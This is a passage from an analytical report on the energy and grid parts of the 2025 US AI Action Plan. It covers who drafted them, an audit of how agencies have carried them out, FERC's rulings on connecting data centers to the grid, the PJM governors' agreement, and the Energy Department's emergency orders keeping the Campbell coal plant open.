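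OSTP, the council and the Energy Department are unlikely to have used the same verbs in the same order by chance. The match is good evidence that they were working from a common program, or at least that one of them adopted another's, but it does not show who wrote the program.

The public dates suggest that the slogan originated in the Action Plan and that the Department of Energy adopted it afterward. No use of it before July 23, 2025, has come to light. In a June 2025 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) described the Office of Electricity's mission as research and development to "strengthen and modernize" the grid. In the next year's request, the department wrote that the office "stabilizes, optimizes, and grows the electricity system".

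The documents may not have been written in the order they were published, though, especially since the council published almost nothing. Agen called the three phases his team's approach and said the administration had already done the first. If Ball's section previewed plans already in motion, the grid program is the obvious candidate. Elliot's move from the Energy Department to the council also links those two offices, whichever way the idea was passed between them. The grid program more likely began with the energy officials than with OSTP, but the evidence is thin. A council or department document from before late April 2025 that used the three steps would nearly settle the question.

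Broadband Breakfast's *Top White House Energy Official Details Plans to Accelerate Nuclear, Grid* (2025) dates similar remarks by Agen to October 15, but the quotations match the September interview, so they should not count as a second statement.

### Who was in charge, and where the accounts conflict

On January 14, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios as the only witness. The hearing charter, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), states that OSTP led the plan's development and "will oversee its implementation". It cites OSTP's own website for this, so it is not independent confirmation. The committee's jurisdiction also covers science agencies far more than power plants, and the charter has only one sentence on permitting and the grid.

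According to Kratsios, Ball and the charter, OSTP led the writing, but all three accounts come from the same office. The claim is convincing because the people with a motive to dispute it have not done so, and neither Agen nor Goldberg is on record as claiming the plan for the council. The accounts best fit a division of labor in which OSTP wrote the text and settled disputes, the departments corrected the parts that concerned them, and the council helped companies with their projects while developing a grid program with the Energy Department. Sacks shared formal responsibility for the plan and promoted data centers in public, but his part in the energy sections is unknown.

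Carla Sands, a supporter of the council at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, told Anchondo and Stevenson in May 2025 that energy issues from all the departments were "funneling up" to the council. But Ball, who was negotiating the plan's text at the time, says he dealt with the agencies directly. Both accounts could be right if Burgum and Wright discussed their departments' comments at the council before sending them to OSTP. Neither secretary is known to have said that this happened, and Ball did not tell Statecraft or Frazier and Rozenshtein which officials reviewed the grid section.

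## What agencies have done since July 2025

Federal agencies have acted on most of the Action Plan, but little of the infrastructure it called for exists yet. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the administration's progress on the plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It rated seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public evidence.

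The audit counted an action only if outsiders could confirm it, so the totals may leave out classified work on data center security. It classed an action as "completed" if an agency had produced an administrative output, such as guidance or a program, whether or not the output had achieved anything.

For the infrastructure pillar, the audit found no completed data centers, new power supply or measurable cuts in permitting and interconnection times attributable to the plan. It attributed this more to the difficulty of building anything in America than to the administration. The lack of new power is unsurprising after 13 months, since power plants take years to build. The lack of evidence on permitting times is more serious, because Kratsios had said he would judge the policy by how quickly projects won approval.

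The audit does not mention the council. According to the audit, Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the White House was coordinating the plan's implementation, and he named "securing energy dominance" as one of its three priorities. OSTP had therefore adopted the council's language, but that does not show that the council was coordinating the implementation.

### Permits, land and chip factories

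The table sets out the audit's evidence on the main infrastructure measures.

| Measure | Who acted | Output by August 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-41 coverage | Permitting Council | Two data center projects: QTS Richmond, then the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio | Evidence of shorter permitting times |
| Federal land | Energy Department | Four sites selected; a company chosen to negotiate a lease at one of them | A final lease or a finished project |
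| Power lines | Energy Department | About $1.9 billion in funding on offer through a program called SPARK | New transmission capacity |
| Large loads | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Orders to six grid operators | Shorter interconnection times |
| Chips | National Institute of Standards and Technology | A research solicitation covering AI in chip design and manufacturing | Faster permits for chip factories |

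Two projects are too few to show whether FAST-41 speeds up permitting for data centers. Even if permitting times fall later, the Action Plan will be only one possible cause. *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* (Plautz and Marshall, 2025) quotes James Coleman, a law professor who expected the administration to win lawsuits with the help of a Supreme Court ruling that agencies need not consider a project's far-reaching environmental effects. He also warned that new categorical exclusions were no "silver bullet", since opponents could still challenge them in court. The permitting act that Trump signed in December 2026 could also shorten permitting times.

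Agencies have made some of their most visible progress on federal land, which Ball had wanted the plan to play down. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a data center with its own power plant. The journalist Mara Hoplamazian reported in September 2026 that Burgum had also held talks with AI companies about public land. He could hold such talks as Secretary of the Interior, so they are not evidence of work by the council.

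### Connecting data centers to the grid

The SPARK money is for upgrades such as reconductoring, which replaces the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power. Reconductoring usually takes less time than building a new line because the route and often the towers are already there. The program fits the "optimize" step that the plan shares with Agen's team, but the Energy Department runs it.

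The rules for connecting data centers to the grid depend on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency that regulates interstate power markets. In October 2025, Wright used a rarely used power to propose that FERC set national rules for connecting large electricity users. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their own rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that this fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reported that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them.

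The first test came from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic, including northern Virginia's large cluster of data centers. PJM had proposed sometimes cutting power to large new loads that did not bring matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the proposal, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

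PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study could help a data center and the plant meant for it connect at the same time. But the rules are still proposals, so the audit's finding on interconnection times probably still holds in December.

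There is no record of the council taking part in the FERC proceeding. Agen told CSIS that his team worked with FERC, but he was referring to gas export terminals.

### The council's agreement on the PJM grid

The council's clearest action on power for AI came in January 2026, when Burgum and Wright signed a statement of principles with governors from the PJM region. The signature page shows that they signed for the council, not for their departments (National Energy Dominance Council, 2026).

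The agreement addresses a weakness in how PJM pays for power plants. PJM pays plants to be available and sets the price by auction, normally for one year at a time. A new gas plant takes decades to pay off, so investors may hesitate to build one based on a one-year price. Burgum, Wright and the governors asked PJM to hold a special auction for new plants. The winners would get 15 years of assured revenue, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the terms.

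The governors promised to use their powers over state utility commissions to charge the cost to new data centers. Data centers that had bought their own capacity, or agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was short of power, would be exempt. FERC's later ruling against PJM does not necessarily undermine this arrangement, because the agreement let the states decide how to allocate costs.

Accounts of the agreement differ on how much it achieved. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) said that technology companies had committed to funding the new plants, worth more than $15 billion. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) said only that Burgum and Wright had joined governors in "urging" PJM to change its rules. CBS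 News likewise reported that the pact "calls on" technology companies to pay. Tiber Creek Group went further than either department and said the council had "deployed" the $15 billion. The signed text fits the Energy Department's more modest description. PJM would have to design the auction and FERC would have to approve the new market rules before companies built the plants.

Even so, the agreement is better evidence of the council's role than anything in the plan. It covers market reform and flexible demand, the two parts of the plan's grid section that did not come from Trump's spring 2025 orders. But it came six months after the plan, so it shows that the council was carrying out these ideas, not that it had proposed them.

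The administration also had a political reason to act. Electricity prices were a top issue in the November 2025 elections, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan*, and New Jersey and Virginia elected Democratic governors who had promised to control those prices.

In March 2026 the White House introduced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, intended to keep the cost of powering data centers off household bills. Nearly 200 more participants joined on July 23, the first anniversary of the Action Plan (Merino, 2026, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households*). A pledge is much weaker than a law, but the December permitting act has since made data centers legally responsible for costs their demand creates.

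### The Energy Department's forecast for 2030

The administration's main technical case for dispatchable power is a grid reliability study that the Energy Department published on July 7, 2025, sixteen days before the Action Plan. Trump had ordered it in April. The department compared supply and demand in each region hour by hour in 2030, under the weather of 12 past years. It assumed that:

- peak demand would grow by about 100 gigawatts, half of it from data centers;
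- plants with 104 gigawatts of capacity would retire;
- companies would add 209 gigawatts, of which only 22 would come from plants that can run at any time.

On these assumptions, expected outages rose from about eight hours a year to more than 800. This is a warning about what would happen if nobody responded rather than a realistic forecast, because utilities and regulators would act long before customers lost power for a month each year. The department also counted only new projects that were already well advanced, which left few additions after 2026. This cautious method excludes most of what developers could still build by 2030, especially solar farms and batteries.

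The study has a similar problem with plant retirements. Utilities often close a plant only after arranging a replacement, so a model that removes the old plant but leaves out later projects can exaggerate the shortage.

The department also modeled a case in which no plants retired, and expected outages still rose roughly thirtyfold. If the demand forecast is right, keeping old plants open would help, but the country would also need a great deal of new supply within five years. The study does not show that all of this new supply must be dispatchable.

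The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) estimated that about 40 gigawatts, or 21 percent, of the PJM region's firm capacity was at risk of retiring by 2030. It also said that PJM had "forced" nearly 17 gigawatts offline since 2020. That is misleading because plant owners, not PJM, decide to retire plants, often because of cost or state policy.

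### Emergency orders for old power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Secretary of Energy to require a power plant to run when he determines an emergency exists. Each recent order has lasted about 90 days, and Wright has repeatedly issued a new one as the last expired. The best-known case is the J.H. Campbell coal plant in western Michigan, which its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned to close on May 31, 2025. Wright issued the first order for the plant eight days before it was due to close.

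The orders direct the regional grid operator, MISO, to work with the owner to keep the plant available. MISO decides when to run it, under instructions to keep costs down. The owner can seek to recover its losses from electricity customers across the region. Wright has used the same authority for other coal plants, including ones in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

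Keeping Campbell open had cost about $259 million by mid-2026, according to financial filings cited in PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). That is about $640,000 a day, consistent with the owner's figure of more than $600,000, which Earthjustice, an environmental law group opposing the orders, cited in May. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reported that the owner's total exceeded $300 million by November. Canary Media, however, reported that the owner's lawyer told the court the net cost had been only $43 million. The same article noted that Consumers Energy had made closing the plant part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040.

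On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously struck down the first Campbell order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the emergency power is "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for situations that need immediate action by the Energy Department rather than by the states, which are responsible for having enough power plants. The court also held that the department's reading of "emergency" would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Two prominent electricity market economists, Joskow and Schmalensee, supported the challengers in *Brief of the Niskanen Center* (2025).

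The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) had defended the department's finding that the Midwest was short of both electricity and the plants to generate it. But the court's reasoning makes the 2030 study much less useful as a defense. A shortage expected in five years may justify building plants or changing market rules, but it is hard to describe as an emergency that requires immediate action.

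In November, Wright issued a seventh Campbell order, which runs until February 12, 2027. Daly (2026) reported in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* that the department had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and was waiting for an answer. The September ruling struck down only the first order, which had expired a year earlier, but the court's reasoning would probably also apply to the seventh.

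The council claims a role in this policy. Agen told CSIS that "we specifically started to use the authorities" to keep coal plants open, although the legal power belongs to Wright. The first Campbell order came two months before the Action Plan, so the plan was endorsing existing Energy Department practice when it recommended against closing critical plants too early.

### Did Campbell prevent a blackout?

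Agen also told CSIS that the Midwest nearly had a blackout in the summer of 2025 and avoided it because "we kept this one coal plant open". He gave no date or figures, but he may have meant June 23, when the regional grid was under stress. *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power* (Greene, 2026) reports that, according to the challengers, one of Campbell's units went offline during that episode and a second had been out since May 23. Their claim makes Agen's account less convincing, although they oppose the orders and the plant's third and largest unit may still have helped.

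The department has a better example from the following winter. Spokeswoman Emily Matthews told the Associated Press that Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, 2026, during severe storms. That is a little under half of the plant's roughly 1,420-megawatt capacity. She said the emergency orders, including Campbell's, had prevented blackouts and "likely saved hundreds of lives".

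The output figure shows that the plant was useful, but whether it was necessary depends on how much spare capacity MISO had. If MISO had 2,000 megawatts to spare at the tightest hour, it could have lost Campbell's 650 without cutting anyone off, but with only 400 it might have had to black out some customers. Neither Agen nor Matthews said how much spare capacity there was, so the claim that the plant was needed remains unproven. Environmental groups told Daly that there was no evidence the plant had ever been needed to prevent an outage.

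### The dispute over wind and solar

Critics had data to support their claim that curbing renewables would slow new supply. Plautz and Marshall reported federal figures showing that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new generation in 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast that the tax law Trump signed in July 2025 would cut additions of these sources through 2030 by 23 percent, or about 117 gigawatts. Interior had also added requirements for wind and solar on federal land. On the day the plan came out, the Energy Department canceled a conditional loan for the Grain Belt Express, a long power line that would carry renewable energy from the Great Plains to eastern cities. Harry Godfrey of Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, called these policies "fundamentally counter-abundance".

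Agen gave the council's answer to CSIS six weeks later. He said that the previous administration had unfairly favored renewables, that taxpayers were paying for intermittent power that had not delivered what was promised, and that projects unable to survive without subsidies should not survive. He said the country needed baseload power, from oil and gas for now and from nuclear plants in the long run.

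His point about intermittency has some merit. A solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum output, and produces little or nothing on a winter evening when demand may be high. The lost 117 gigawatts would therefore have supplied much less energy than the same capacity of gas plants running steadily. Batteries can store solar power for the evening, but most cannot cover several dark days in a row.

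The objection about speed still holds even though wind and solar are intermittent. Plautz and Marshall reported that a new gas plant would take at least five years because of equipment backlogs. A company that started one when the Action Plan came out would finish it in mid-2030 at the earliest, around the time the Energy Department expects the shortage to be severe. Until then, most additional power has to come from existing plants or from sources that companies can build sooner, mainly solar farms and batteries. On this timetable, it makes sense for the administration to try to keep old plants open, but not to restrict wind and solar.

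The argument about subsidies is weaker still. Brian Dabbs of E&E News asked Agen why nuclear power, which also relies heavily on tax breaks, should be an exception. Agen replied that nuclear plants needed investment to get ahead, would provide reliable power and could use more American materials than wind or solar. Those may be good reasons to subsidize nuclear plants, but accepting them means accepting that a power source can deserve subsidies before it can survive without them.
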